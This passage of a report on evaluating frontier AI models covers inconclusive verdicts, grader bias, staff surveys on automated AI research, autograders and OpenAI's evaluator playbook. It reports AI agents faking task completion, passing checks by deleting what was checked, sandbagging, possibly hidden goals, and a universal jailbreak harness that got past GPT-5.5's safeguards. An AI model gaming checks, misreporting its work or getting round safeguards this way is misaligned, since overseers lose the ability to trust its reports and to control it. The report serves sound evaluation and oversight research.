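A test can also settle one question and leave another open. Zhu and Chang (2026), in *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh*, therefore replace the overall verdict with a separate label for each claim. They planted faults in a simulated decision-making system and checked whether the faults showed up in its behavior. The system's decisions determine which of its parts it uses, and a fault in an unused part does not show up. Similarly, a hacking agent that never reaches the server provides no evidence of what it could do there.

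"Refuse" means giving no score because there is too little data. Zhu and Chang fixed the minimum amount of data in advance, and 18 of their 72 combinations of component and operating condition fell short of it. "Not detected" therefore means they had enough data and saw no fault.

"Decompose" means reporting the claims separately. One label records whether the planned protocol ran, and another whether the results confirm a safety limit. Evaluators report coverage as plain counts. They mark each remaining hypothesis "pass", "fail" or "not estimable". A good result on one hypothesis can't make up for a bad result on another.

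"Refresh" means updating the reference data when conditions change. One detector raised alarms in 29 of 45 fault-free batches, but in none of the 15 that matched its reference conditions. The other 30 batches came from different conditions, so the alarms showed that the reference was out of date, and 64% would be misleading as a false-alarm rate.

Zhu and Chang's safety limit allowed false detections in at most 20% of components. They found none in 20 components, which put the upper bound on the rate at 13.9%, and reported "safety confirmed". If the cyber evaluators had also chosen a 20% limit, their fourteen failures would have been enough to meet it. Zhu and Chang warn against copying their thresholds, which they developed for one simulator.

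### Favorable numbers without the required evidence

Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, gives an example in which a good result was not enough. An AI model wrote a program that generated the shape of part of an aircraft wing, and conventional software calculated the stresses in it. Before the run, Tan had required the stress to be below a limit and to change by no more than 5% when the software divided the part into smaller pieces. A larger change could mean that the stress figure depended on how finely the part was divided.

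The highest relevant stress was only 53% of the limit. But the last refinement had changed it by 25.9%, so Tan recorded "adjudicate" instead of a pass, which means an authorized person must decide. The label doesn't imply that the part is safe or unsafe. A later check suggested that the instability was confined to the ends of the part, but Tan didn't use it to change the verdict because it wasn't in the original plan. Any improved rule could only be applied in a new run.

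The fourteen failures in the cyber evaluation are also favorable numbers without the required evidence. Tan's limit on retries would be useful in that evaluation too. Tan allowed the AI model three attempts at the program. If all three failed, an engineer's version would go through the same checks, and if that also failed, Tan would stop the work and record the halt. One start failed because of an operator's error before the program ran, and Tan did not count it as an attempt. That is fair if the logs can be used to verify the error, but without logs an evaluator could restart indefinitely.

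Tan was also the adjudicator, so the case doesn't test whether the procedure would restrain someone with an interest in the result.

### Naming who accepts the remaining doubt

In *The Illusion of Evaluation*, Palia, Gully and Brooks (2026) propose that when a company goes ahead despite remaining doubt, the record should name the person who accepted that doubt. The three work at Microsoft and write about products built on AI models.

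In one proposal, the record starts with the proposed decision and the exact claim that decision depends on. Reviewers then classify the evidence as supporting, partially supporting, not supporting, contradicting or indeterminate, and state the narrowest claim it supports. The grades have no numerical boundaries, so reviewers could disagree about borderline cases.

If the evidence contradicts the claim, the company should not approve the decision on that basis unless it fixes the problem, revises the claim or finds another argument. If the evidence is indeterminate, nobody may turn it into a positive safety claim, but the company can improve the test or record "insufficient evidence" as the outcome. If someone accepts the remaining uncertainty, the record must explain why it is tolerable and specify restrictions, monitoring and an expiry date.

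Starting with the decision also makes it harder to weaken the claim afterwards. If the crashes were unrelated to the model, the fourteen failures support the claim that the success rate is below 20%, but that isn't enough if the release depends on a rate below 15%.

The table applies each scheme to the cyber evaluation, assuming that its rules treat crashed runs as missing evidence.

| Scheme | Report | What follows |
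|---|---|---|
| Ning and colleagues | Inconclusive: audit incomplete | Repair the range and replace the lost runs under a rule set in advance |
| Zhu and Chang | Planned protocol not executed; 14 of 20 runs scored; rate below 15% not confirmed; skill at the server not estimable | No overall verdict; get more evidence on the unanswered questions |
| Tan | Adjudicate | An authorized person judges the result without changing the criteria |
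| Palia and colleagues | Indeterminate for "below 15%" | No safety claim; get more evidence, restrict the model, or name who accepts the doubt |

Zhu and Chang's version gives readers the most information about the model. Only three runs reached the server, so three failures would not be surprising even if the model could take control of it in 63% of such runs.

### How "inconclusive" can be abused

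A developer that would have to add expensive safeguards after a "ruled in" verdict may prefer "inconclusive" if that outcome has no consequences. To get it, the developer could leave a faulty test unrepaired or refuse to hand over logs. *Operational Identity* (2026), a paper on auditing software, notes that privacy, security and trade-secret restrictions often prevent a verdict. It warns against grouping these cases with passes, because a system that nobody can examine would then appear to comply.

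Even a justified verdict of "inconclusive", like Anthropic's on the influence-campaign test of Mythos 5.1, needs a stated consequence. A developer can find weaknesses in almost any test, and may look harder for them when the result is unwelcome.

One protection is to decide in advance who is responsible for each piece of evidence. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) apply this idea to software agents in *Bounded Loops*. When an automatic check can't read a file, either the agent's work is bad or the check is broken. They decide which by looking at who was responsible for the file. If it was the agent, a missing file counts against the agent's work. They found 47 checks in their own released software that an agent could pass by deleting what was being checked. Similarly, if a developer agreed to provide logs and didn't, the missing logs should count against its claim that the model is safe.

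Missing evidence also shouldn't cancel a success. In *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety test for coding agents, verified harm still counts if the run later breaks down. If no harm has been verified and evidence collection fails, the result is unresolved rather than safe. The cyber evaluators should therefore examine the six crashed runs first. If a log shows that the model controlled the server before the crash, that run is a success.

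An inconclusive verdict also needs a default. *AgentStripes* (2026), which rates the maturity of AI agents, gives a range when evidence for an essential requirement is missing and uses the lower end as the headline rating. The equivalent in a test for danger is to use the higher end. If all six lost runs had succeeded, the model would have scored 30%, twice the threshold. This estimate is very pessimistic, but it gives the developer a reason to get the test repaired.

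In the cyber evaluation, the rule could allow two weeks to repair the range and replace the six runs, with at most one further round of repairs. Until then, the developer would apply the safeguards for a model that has reached the threshold, in line with METR's default. If the deadline passed, the safeguards would stay in place, but the published verdict would still be "inconclusive".

This default would also give the developer a reason to push for a verdict of "ruled out", for example by having crashes counted as failures. Setting a rule in advance helps, but someone still has to decide which runs count as crashes.

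### Whether richer verdicts improve decisions

Nobody appears to have tested whether decision-makers do better with these verdicts than with two outcomes. Palia and colleagues say their record should remain a proposal until studies show, for example, that it affects decisions or improves agreement among reviewers. They also warn that it could become "compliance theater" if companies reward people for filling it in rather than for reasoning well. The other three schemes have only demonstrations by the people who proposed them.

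The phone-agent study shows that a third outcome, in which the agent fails to do anything useful, can be informative. This outcome became more common when Tang and colleagues removed the screen images, which suggests that it reflects ability rather than caution. But they didn't test whether this information helped anyone make better decisions.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) offers some discouraging related evidence. It describes an outside review of Google DeepMind's argument that its models cannot scheme. Two reviewers rated how strongly each piece of evidence supported the argument. They found the exercise valuable because it made them examine the evidence from different angles, but the ratings were "not directly useful". The ratings were highly subjective, the pieces of evidence overlapped, and the main disputes were about whether the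 tests measured the right ability and would predict behavior in real use.

Finer grades of evidence can't settle such disputes. Stating the reason for an inconclusive verdict seems more likely to help, because a broken test, too few runs and weak elicitation each need a different remedy. Researchers could check this by giving safety panels the same results in both formats and comparing their decisions.

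## When a developer's staff and models grade its AI: the case of AI research ability

Any grading scheme requires someone who can tell whether a run succeeded, which is hard when the capability being tested is AI research. Developers test for this capability because a model that can do their own researchers' work could speed up the development of its successors, perhaps so much that no one could prepare safeguards in time.

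A computer can score parts of AI research, such as whether code runs or whether a change makes training faster. But researchers also choose which questions to pursue, notice when a good result comes from a flaw in the experiment, and abandon ideas that aren't working. Open research questions have no answer key, and it may take months to learn whether a choice was good. Anthropic has tried to measure this judgment by comparing the next step a model would take in a research session with the step a person chose, which requires a person or a model to decide which step is better. gentic.news reports that the best model's choice was judged better than the person's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

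Tests that a computer can score also become too easy. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 did so well on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work that the tests could no longer rule anything out, so the company asked its staff instead. METR similarly used other evidence to judge GPT-5.6 Sol after its own measurement failed.

### The staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6

Sixteen Anthropic employees answered the survey. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could be a drop-in replacement for an "L4", an entry-level researcher at the company, within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffolding and tools. The lowest probability they could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

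Eleven people chose that answer and five didn't. Anthropic asked the five what they had meant. It reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Its February 2026 Risk Report then stated that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* shows that this was not quite true. One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic thought this person "was clearly answering something different", but METR objected to counting a missing answer as a "no" and expected Anthropic to correct the report.

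Anthropic relied mainly on the survey to rule out that Opus 4.6 could automate AI research, and therefore to call the risk of catastrophe from automated research very low. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but instead of the survey it relied on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. METR (2026) would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had only had Anthropic's evidence.

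METR's most serious objection was to the answer options. If all 16 people had thought there was a 40% chance that the model could replace an entry-level researcher, they would all have ticked "unlikely", and Anthropic could have reported the same unanimous result. METR suggested adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people enter any percentage. It also doubted that staff could judge how well a model would perform with better elicitation, especially if they had spent little time with it.

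The survey's wording may also have encouraged low answers. Staff read at the start that the survey was one of the main inputs for deciding whether the model needed stricter safeguards, and the key question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR considered the wording, the small sample and the follow-up messages minor problems. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, although it saw only summaries of what they discussed.

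The follow-ups could have biased the result even without any pressure, because Anthropic contacted only people whose answers suggested danger. Suppose four of 16 people think a model could replace a researcher, but two of them and two of the other 12 misread the question and tick the wrong answer. The errors cancel out, and the survey correctly shows four against 12. If the company then questions only the four who gave the alarming answer, it corrects the two who misread the question and reports two against 14. METR's 2024 protocol guards against such one-sided correction by treating exclusions that lower a model's score as a warning sign. Anthropic could have avoided the problem by following up with everyone.

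METR also thought the survey asked about the wrong ability. If AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analyzed the results while people only set the direction, progress could speed up enormously without the model fully replacing anyone. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes an updated threshold for the automation of AI research. The threshold Anthropic applied that autumn concerns whether AI-assisted research has doubled the pace at which AI capabilities improve.

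### Polls about productivity

Anthropic has also asked its staff how much more they get done with AI. In March 2026, the median answer among 130 research staff was that Claude Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much, according to gentic.news. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that by October, users of the company's most capable internal model put their productivity at about 12 times what it would have been without AI. That was double what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

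The October figure comes mostly from informal polls on the company's Slack. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered these polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

A standard formula for partly automated work shows how large the difference can be. If AI makes a fraction *f* of the work *s* times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole process speeds up by

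*S* = 1 / [(1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*]

If AI makes half the work 12 times as fast, the whole process becomes only about 1.8 times as fast, because the other half takes as long as before. Even if the first half took no time at all, the whole process would be only twice as fast. Anthropic's staff could therefore be right about the speedup on their own tasks while the company's models improved about twice as fast. They may also have overestimated how much AI helped them.

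### The R&D Automation Index

In September 2026, Anthropic published the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. The measure doesn't depend on what staff remember or believe. It uses a scale from the research organization Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works with no human in the loop). At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", which Raj's *AI is now building AI* describes as completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

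Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and no area Anthropic measured had reached AL5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic got these figures by examining internal work records, including Slack messages and other documents. Anthropic acknowledges that its own models did the rating. It also listed the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work among the difficulties of such measurements, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

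February's figure provides a partial check on this kind of error. The total for that month was below 1%, which would have been impossible if Claude regularly rated 5% of less automated work as "led". If Claude rated work the same way in August, this kind of error explains less than one of the 26 percentage points.

Those habits may have changed, however, because the work changed. As AI takes on larger parts of a task, more of the work falls near the line between "collaborates" and "leads", where a rater is more likely to make mistakes. Some of the records may also be AI agents' own accounts of what they did. About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time in August. METR has found that agents facing hard tasks sometimes make it look as if they have completed them when they haven't.

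A better check would be for people to rate a random sample of the same tasks without seeing Claude's ratings. Neither Mint nor Raj mentions such a comparison. Anthropic does plan to have independent evaluators monitor its key metrics. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that these evaluators will have access comparable to that of Anthropic's employees.

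Even a perfectly accurate index would not show whether the model had reached Anthropic's threshold. The index measures how much of the work AI does, and a company could hand a quarter of its tasks to AI without moving much faster if those tasks had not been limiting its progress.

### Whether the pace has doubled

In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released the week after the index, Anthropic found no sustained doubling of the pace of development. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times. That estimate alone does not rule out a doubling, which would also be a speedup of at least 1.5 times.

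Anthropic had been similarly close to the threshold in its August Risk Report. The public version stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR read, was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version's central estimate was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a speedup of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

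METR then spent 11 weeks examining the question itself, with access to internal data and interviews with about 15 employees, and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on November 5. Its main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores. On this index, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

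The estimate depends on which models it covers and how the analyst treats the benchmarks.

| Estimate | Speedup |
|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5 |
| Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 |
| METR, with Anthropic's unreleased models | 1.9 |
| METR, with other companies' models added | 1.4 |
| METR, across different treatments of the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |

The last two rows come from Lorica (2026), *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Infobae attributes the difference between 1.7 and 1.9 to METR's inclusion of newer, unreleased models. METR warned that the index might exaggerate the real improvement because its tasks are easy to check. Replacing staff opinions with benchmark scores brings back the original problem, because the scores leave out the parts of research that are hardest to grade.

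The interval from 1.5 to 2.8 contains the threshold of 2, so the verdict under the rule for upper and lower bounds is inconclusive. Similarly, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the July models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, though it also concludes that catastrophic risk from them was low. METR's Ajeya Cotra, whom thezvi quotes, thought the models had probably crossed the threshold.

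Anthropic published two different verdicts on consecutive days. On November 9, it wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it didn't consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". On November 10, it said in a financial filing that it had determined that the company had met the threshold. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, because the card is about one model and the filing is about where Anthropic expects its research to go. Anthropic based its determination about the company on its overall rate of progress and the models it expects to build, not on what it had observed in current models.

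This is an unusual way to rule a capability in, but it is sensible when the evidence is this imprecise. A sustained doubling will have been going on for a while before anyone can measure it with confidence.

### Researchers as graders of AI research

Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, avoided relying on the developer's judgment. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not look up the findings. The agents did all the engineering. The papers' original authors graded both results and rejected them. To check whether the outcome depended on the model, the researchers repeated one case with GPT-5.6 Sol and got similar results.

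This is compatible with the Automation Index, for which Anthropic counted pieces of work, whereas Kirgis and colleagues asked for a whole project. An agent can lead many separate tasks under supervision and still fail to turn an open question into a result that specialists accept.

Two cases are very few, though. If the agents produced acceptable results in 70% of such projects, they would still fail twice in a row 9% of the time, and the 95% upper bound on their success rate after two failures is 78%. The study is more useful for showing that good engineering doesn't guarantee good research than for estimating how often agents fail.

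Authors who have worked on a question for months are well placed to spot a shallow answer to it, but they may favor their own approach. A stronger test would mix the agents' papers with attempts by human researchers and hide which were which, as the graders in the laboratory trial of novices did with samples. If the authors also rejected most of the human attempts, their rejection of the agents' work would be weaker evidence about AI's research ability.

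### Language models as graders

Specialists' time is expensive, so evaluators increasingly use language models as graders, or "autograders". Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a RAND study, compared five ways of setting one up:

- *Single rubric*: give the model the whole grading guide in one prompt.
- *Metaprompting*: have a model rewrite the guide in more detail first.
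- *List of items*: check each required element separately and add up the results.
- *Criteria decomposition*: have a model break the guide into weighted sub-criteria.
- *Prompt optimization*: let software search for the prompt with the lowest error on examples that a model wrote.

Dev and colleagues tested these methods with five models on four kinds of work that experts had already graded: school students' essays, chatbots' responses to harmful requests, answers to specialized biology questions, and records of AI agents trying to order DNA. They did not try every method on every kind of work. The table shows the average distance between GPT-4.1's grades and the experts', as a percentage of the grading scale.

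| Method | Essays | Harmful requests | Biology answers | DNA orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single rubric | 13.4 | 9.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 |
| Metaprompting | 13.1 | 43.6 | 12.9 | 13.3 |
| List of items | – | – | 14.4 | 8.6 |
| Criteria decomposition | 13.6 | 23.5 | – | – |
| Prompt optimization | 20.2 | 46.9 | 12.2 | 18.8 |

The simplest method did best or nearly best throughout. On DNA orders, which experts graded from 0 to 6, GPT-4.1 with a single rubric was off by about a quarter of a point on average. Smaller models sometimes did better when they checked one item at a time. Claude 3.5 Haiku's error on biology answers, for example, fell from 26.3% to 15.5%.

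The elaborate methods could fail badly. With the optimized prompt, four of the five models had the same error on DNA orders, 18.8%, which suggests that they were giving identical grades and perhaps hardly reading the work. Dev and colleagues think the optimization fitted the prompt too closely to the artificial examples. Evaluators who saw only that several graders agreed could have mistaken this for reliability.

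Dev and colleagues also compared the best autograder with non-experts. The autograder cost less than a thousandth as much, and its error was 3 points lower on essays and 1.5 points lower on biology answers. Only the essay difference was statistically significant in their most cautious analysis, and only three people graded each kind of work.

These results are encouraging for routine grading but hard to extend to AI research. School students wrote the essays, and Mistral-7B, a small and fairly weak model, wrote the biology answers. A grader that can assess work far below its own level may do much worse on work at or above it. The graders were also older models, mostly from OpenAI. They used guides in which experts had listed what a good answer should contain, and such guides are difficult to write for open research questions.

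In *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, published by Britain's AISI, Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen recommend that such guides describe in detail what makes an answer correct, partially correct or incorrect. They also recommend revising the question and the guide together. If the guide requires two of five possible points, the question has to ask for two. AISI usually has people or AI systems try the questions over two or three rounds, and treats difficulty in grading the answers as a sign that the guide needs work. In its example prompt, AISI tells the grader not to use information from outside the guide and to record refusals separately from wrong answers.

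AISI then compares the grader with human experts on a sample of answers. It measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Its finished question sets typically reach 0.75 to 0.90. Asking the grader to reason before grading and showing it a few graded examples helped most. Taking the most common of about five repeated grades helped somewhat less.

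### Whether models favor their own work

Self-preference is a particular concern with the Automation Index because Claude was rating Claude's work. Dev and colleagues list self-preference among the known biases of language models as judges. But Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen found no evidence that their autograders favored their own outputs, and contrasted this with research on more subjective grading.

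The difference between detailed guides and subjective grading may explain the disagreement. A grader has little room to favor one style over another when it only checks whether an answer contains certain points, but much more when it must decide whether an idea is promising or whether Claude did most of the work on a task. Grading AI research is closer to the subjective case, so evaluators probably shouldn't apply AISI's reassuring result to it without a new check.

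Anthropic also uses Claude to review its safety arguments. Its August Risk Report includes Claude's review of the company's assessment of the risk from misaligned models. Claude may find real mistakes, but a favorable review would look the same whether or not the model had hidden goals.

### Noisy graders and biased graders

A noisy grader errs in both directions, while a biased one tends to err in the same direction, so averaging more grades reduces noise but not bias. If three graders' scores for a paper are each off by a random amount of up to a point, the average will usually be closer to the correct score than any one of them. But if all three graders add a point for confident writing, the average will be a point too high.

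Noise can still bias a success *rate*. Suppose a grader marks 10% of failures as successes and 10% of successes as failures. If a model's true success rate is *t*, the rate the grader reports is

0.9*t* + 0.1(1 − *t*)

When the true rate is 50%, the errors cancel out. But when it is 5%, the grader reports 14%, because there are many more failures to misread than successes. With a danger threshold of 10%, evaluators would overestimate the model. They can correct for this if they know the grader's error rates. If *a* is the share of failures it accepts and *m* is the share of successes it misses, the corrected rate is

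(reported rate − *a*) / (1 − *a* − *m*)

which gives (14% − 10%) / 80%, or 5%.

Evaluators who know only the direction of a grader's bias can still tell which verdicts to trust. Suppose a strict grader never counts a failure as a success but misses 30% of successes. Any success it reports is real. But if it reports none in 40 runs, the upper bound of 7.2% applies only to successes that this grader would recognize. The bound on the true success rate is 7.2% divided by 0.7, or 10.3%, so with a 10% threshold the verdict changes from "ruled out" to "inconclusive". If a lenient grader accepts some failures but misses no successes, evaluators need to check the successes it reports but can rely on a finding of none.

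The wording and follow-ups of the Opus 4.6 survey made low answers more likely, which was the worse kind of bias because Anthropic used the survey to rule the capability out. The productivity polls probably overstate the gain, so they are poor evidence that research has sped up twelvefold. But if staff had reported no gain at all, that would have been fairly good evidence against a large speedup.

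To estimate a model grader's errors, evaluators need answers that experts have also graded. AISI typically gets 50 such answers for each question set when it tests a new system, because a grader that is accurate on a weaker model's answers may not be on a stronger model's. Even if the experts failed all 50 answers and the grader agreed every time, it might still be passing up to 5.8% of failed answers. That could matter a great deal if the threshold is 10%, and much more if it is 1%.

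## Outside evaluators and the argument for separating the two roles

Evaluators can measure a grader's errors by comparing its grades with those of experts. Correcting for people who want a particular result is harder, especially if they also ran the tests. One remedy is to have different people do the elicitation and the grading, which would prevent some errors but would not fix weak elicitation.

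### The argument for separate graders

Suppose a model attempts a hacking task 40 times, and the danger threshold is a 10% success rate. It clearly fails 39 times. In the other run, it obtains an administrator's password, but the run ends before it can log in. If the grader counts that run as a failure, the upper bound on the success rate is 7.2% and the evidence rules out the capability. If the grader counts it as a success, the upper bound is 11.3% and the verdict is inconclusive.

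People who have spent weeks on elicitation may want to count a doubtful run as a success, because a success would show their work paid off. They may also class too many failures as spurious if they believe their next fix would have worked. A developer's staff may lean the other way, since a low score can let the company release the model without expensive safeguards. Even an honest grader who knows what result colleagues want can have a decent reason for each decision and still decide most of the doubtful runs in the same direction.

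A grader who did not build the test harness has no stake in defending it. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* argues that outside evaluations often have legitimacy because the evaluators have no conflict of interest, including when they choose which risks to test. The choice of risks matters because a developer can get a reassuring report by leaving out the worrying tests.

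Outside evaluators can have conflicts of interest too. If a developer decides each time whether to invite them back, they may hesitate to publish an unwelcome verdict.

### The argument for one team

The people who built a harness are often the best judges of why a run failed. Suppose a model stops halfway through a task and reports that a file doesn't exist. A separate grader may record a real failure, while the person who set up the test knows that the harness deletes temporary files after an hour. METR's distinction between spurious and real failures also depends on what the team had tried on its development tasks, which a grader can't learn from a single run's transcript.

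Qualified people are also scarce. The experts who chaired the drafting of the EU's code for the most advanced models wanted the European Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 staff. In a statement accompanying the Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they called the market for world-class talent interested in government work "extremely tight". An organization with four people who understand both virology and language models may not want to keep two of them out of elicitation.

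Some of the material is dangerous, and every additional grader could leak it. But separating the roles can also limit what each person sees. A grader of biology answers needs the answers and the scoring guide, but not the jailbreak that produced the answers. AISI divides its staff into groups with named lists and gives each group only the access it needs. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists separation of duties among the security measures that AI companies could borrow from other industries. However, a grader who sees less of the setup is also worse at recognizing a spurious failure.

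Handovers take time that evaluators often don't have. Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. If a team has five working days and separate grading takes two, the team loses 40% of its time for elicitation. The grades may be fairer, but the model is more likely to look weaker than it is.

AISI reduces this problem by doing much of the work before it gets the model. It writes down the scoring protocol, the planned analysis and the kinds of headline claims it expects to make, and has them reviewed. It sets guidelines for elicitation but leaves the final prompts and tools open, because staff have to adapt those to the model. Planning the scoring and analysis in advance limits how far anyone can change the grading rules to suit the results, even if the same people do both jobs.

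### What each arrangement can catch

Evaluators can choose from at least five arrangements.

| Arrangement | Errors it can catch | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| One team elicits and grades | Faults that the team recognizes in its own harness | Bias toward the result it wants; methods it never tried |
| Blinded grading within the team | Grades that follow the grader's hopes | Mistakes the whole team shares; weak elicitation |
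| Fixed automatic scorer | Standards that change between runs or models | Cheating; correct answers the scoring rule didn't anticipate; crashes counted as failures |
| Outside review of transcripts | Successes and failures that the team classified wrongly | Abilities that appear in no transcript |
| Second team elicits afresh | Weak elicitation by the first team | Methods neither team knows; flaws in a task both teams use |

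Blinding the grader takes little work. A colleague can remove the model's name from the transcripts, mix them with runs by an older model, and not tell the grader how many successes would change the verdict. Blinding is less reliable here than in the laboratory trial of novices, where a DNA sample did not show who had used AI, because a transcript's style or the tools used in it may reveal which model wrote it.

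Reviewers of transcripts need every run, including those the team abandoned. Otherwise the team can influence the result by choosing what to send.

A second team is the most expensive option, and it helps only if it thinks differently from the first. Suppose each team has a 70% chance of finding the method that brings out a model's ability. If their results are independent, the chance that both miss it is 9%. But if the second team starts from the first team's prompts and tools, it may fail whenever the first team does, and the chance that both miss it stays near 30%.

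Evaluators can also combine these arrangements. The eliciting team could mark each run it considers doubtful, explain what went wrong and propose a fix. A grader who doesn't know the threshold would then decide how to count those runs. The grader would do the same for a random sample of the other runs, because the team might have overlooked or left out some doubtful ones. If the team and the grader disagreed about a run, the report would give the verdict both ways, much as METR published three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol. This uses the eliciting team's knowledge without giving the team the final decision, and the grader doesn't have to read every run.

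### Why a perfect grader can still clear a dangerous model

A grader can judge only the runs that took place. Even without grading errors, the reported success rate is an estimate of how often the model succeeds with the harness the team used. The danger depends on how often it would succeed with the best harness a relevant attacker could build, and better grading cannot reduce the difference between those two rates.

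In the earlier example, a model succeeds 5% of the time with a poor scaffold and 71% with a good one, and the threshold is 10%. With the good scaffold, even a biased grader who misses three in ten successes would report about 50% and correctly place the model far above the threshold. With the poor scaffold, a perfect grader would report about 5% and wrongly place it below.

A separate grader could make this error more persuasive, because readers may trust a low score more when it comes from an outsider than when it comes from the developer.

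Reading transcripts sometimes helps reviewers spot failures caused by the harness. In its playbook for outside evaluators, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 does better on long simulated cyberattacks when the harness uses compaction, which preserves the important parts of earlier work as the interaction grows. A reviewer who saw the model repeatedly forget a password it had already found might suspect the harness. But to identify missing compaction as the likely cause, the reviewer would have to know that compaction exists and that this model uses it well. People with experience of elicitation are therefore better suited to reviewing failures than people who only grade.

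*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that developers publish the assumptions on which their evaluations depend, including that the elicitation was adequate, and justify each one. Outside experts would then judge the justifications. If the experts found them inadequate, nobody could use the evaluation to argue that the model was safe, and regulators could stop development.

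Barnett and Thiergart see no clear way to justify the elicitation of a model that acts on its own, so regulators who applied their rule strictly might have to stop much development. A weaker rule that only required publication would still be useful, because readers could see which assumption a low score depends on.

### OpenAI's playbook for outside evaluations

The playbook, which OpenAI published in May 2026, recommends that every report state the claim its test was meant to support. It distinguishes three kinds of claim that need different harnesses.

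To show what a model can do, evaluators should use the strongest setup a capable user could reasonably build. To compare models, they should keep the tasks, scoring and budget fixed and use either one harness for all of them or a fixed set chosen in advance. To test safeguards, they should attack as the relevant adversary would, within a defined budget.

A test that is good for one of these purposes can mislead when evaluators use it for another. OpenAI gives METR's time horizons as an example of a comparison, since METR runs different models on the same tasks with a small set of shared scaffolds. A low time horizon is therefore good evidence that a model is less capable than others under those conditions, but weaker evidence that nobody could get better performance from it.

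OpenAI describes a test of GPT-5.5's safeguards in which AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak. They used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to build a harness that inserted the jailbreak into each exchange and kept using it after the model blocked a request. The jailbreak produced forbidden cyber content for all the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied. Testers who only typed prompts by hand might have judged the safeguards much stronger. OpenAI also warns that testers with a far larger budget than any real attacker can exaggerate the danger.

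Reports should also explain how evaluators checked for cheating, refusals, leaked answers, broken tasks and sandbagging. For refusals, OpenAI wants reports to include the number of affected runs. A score of 2 out of 40 tasks should be read quite differently if the model refused 25 of them.

The playbook's most useful rule for verdicts is that evaluators should call a model's score a lower bound if it is still rising at the largest budget tested. OpenAI's example is AISI's work on cyber ranges, where raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and scores had still not leveled off. If that is a relative gain, a model that completed 10 steps of an attack with the smaller budget could complete about 16 with the larger one.

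Suppose, for example, that a score of 40% would indicate danger, and a model scores 20% with a budget of 10 million tokens, 26% with 30 million and 32% with 100 million. All three scores are below the threshold, but each rough tripling of the budget added six points, and if that continued, the score would pass 40% before the budget reached a billion tokens. The evaluators should therefore report "at least 32%". They can rule the capability out only if they can show that the attackers they are worried about couldn't afford a budget large enough to reach 40%.

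A curve that has stopped rising is better evidence of a limit, but only for the harness used. A model that loses track of its work may not benefit from more tokens but might improve a lot with compaction.

OpenAI also suggests reporting the expected cost of each success. If a model succeeds in 2% of attempts and each attempt costs $100, one success costs $5,000 on average. Many attackers could afford that, so a low success rate can be falsely reassuring.

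The playbook comes from OpenAI, whose own models are the subject of these tests, and some of its support for evaluators could make their work less independent. OpenAI gives them guidance on getting the best performance from its models and asks them to run at least a baseline test with Codex. This is valuable because outsiders with a few days can't rediscover everything the developer knows. AISI likewise wants regular technical discussions with the developer's staff before and during a test. But if the guidance leaves out an effective method, the developer's team and the outside team may both miss it. An outside team should therefore try the recommended setup and at least one of its own.

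### Fixed scoring and flexible elicitation

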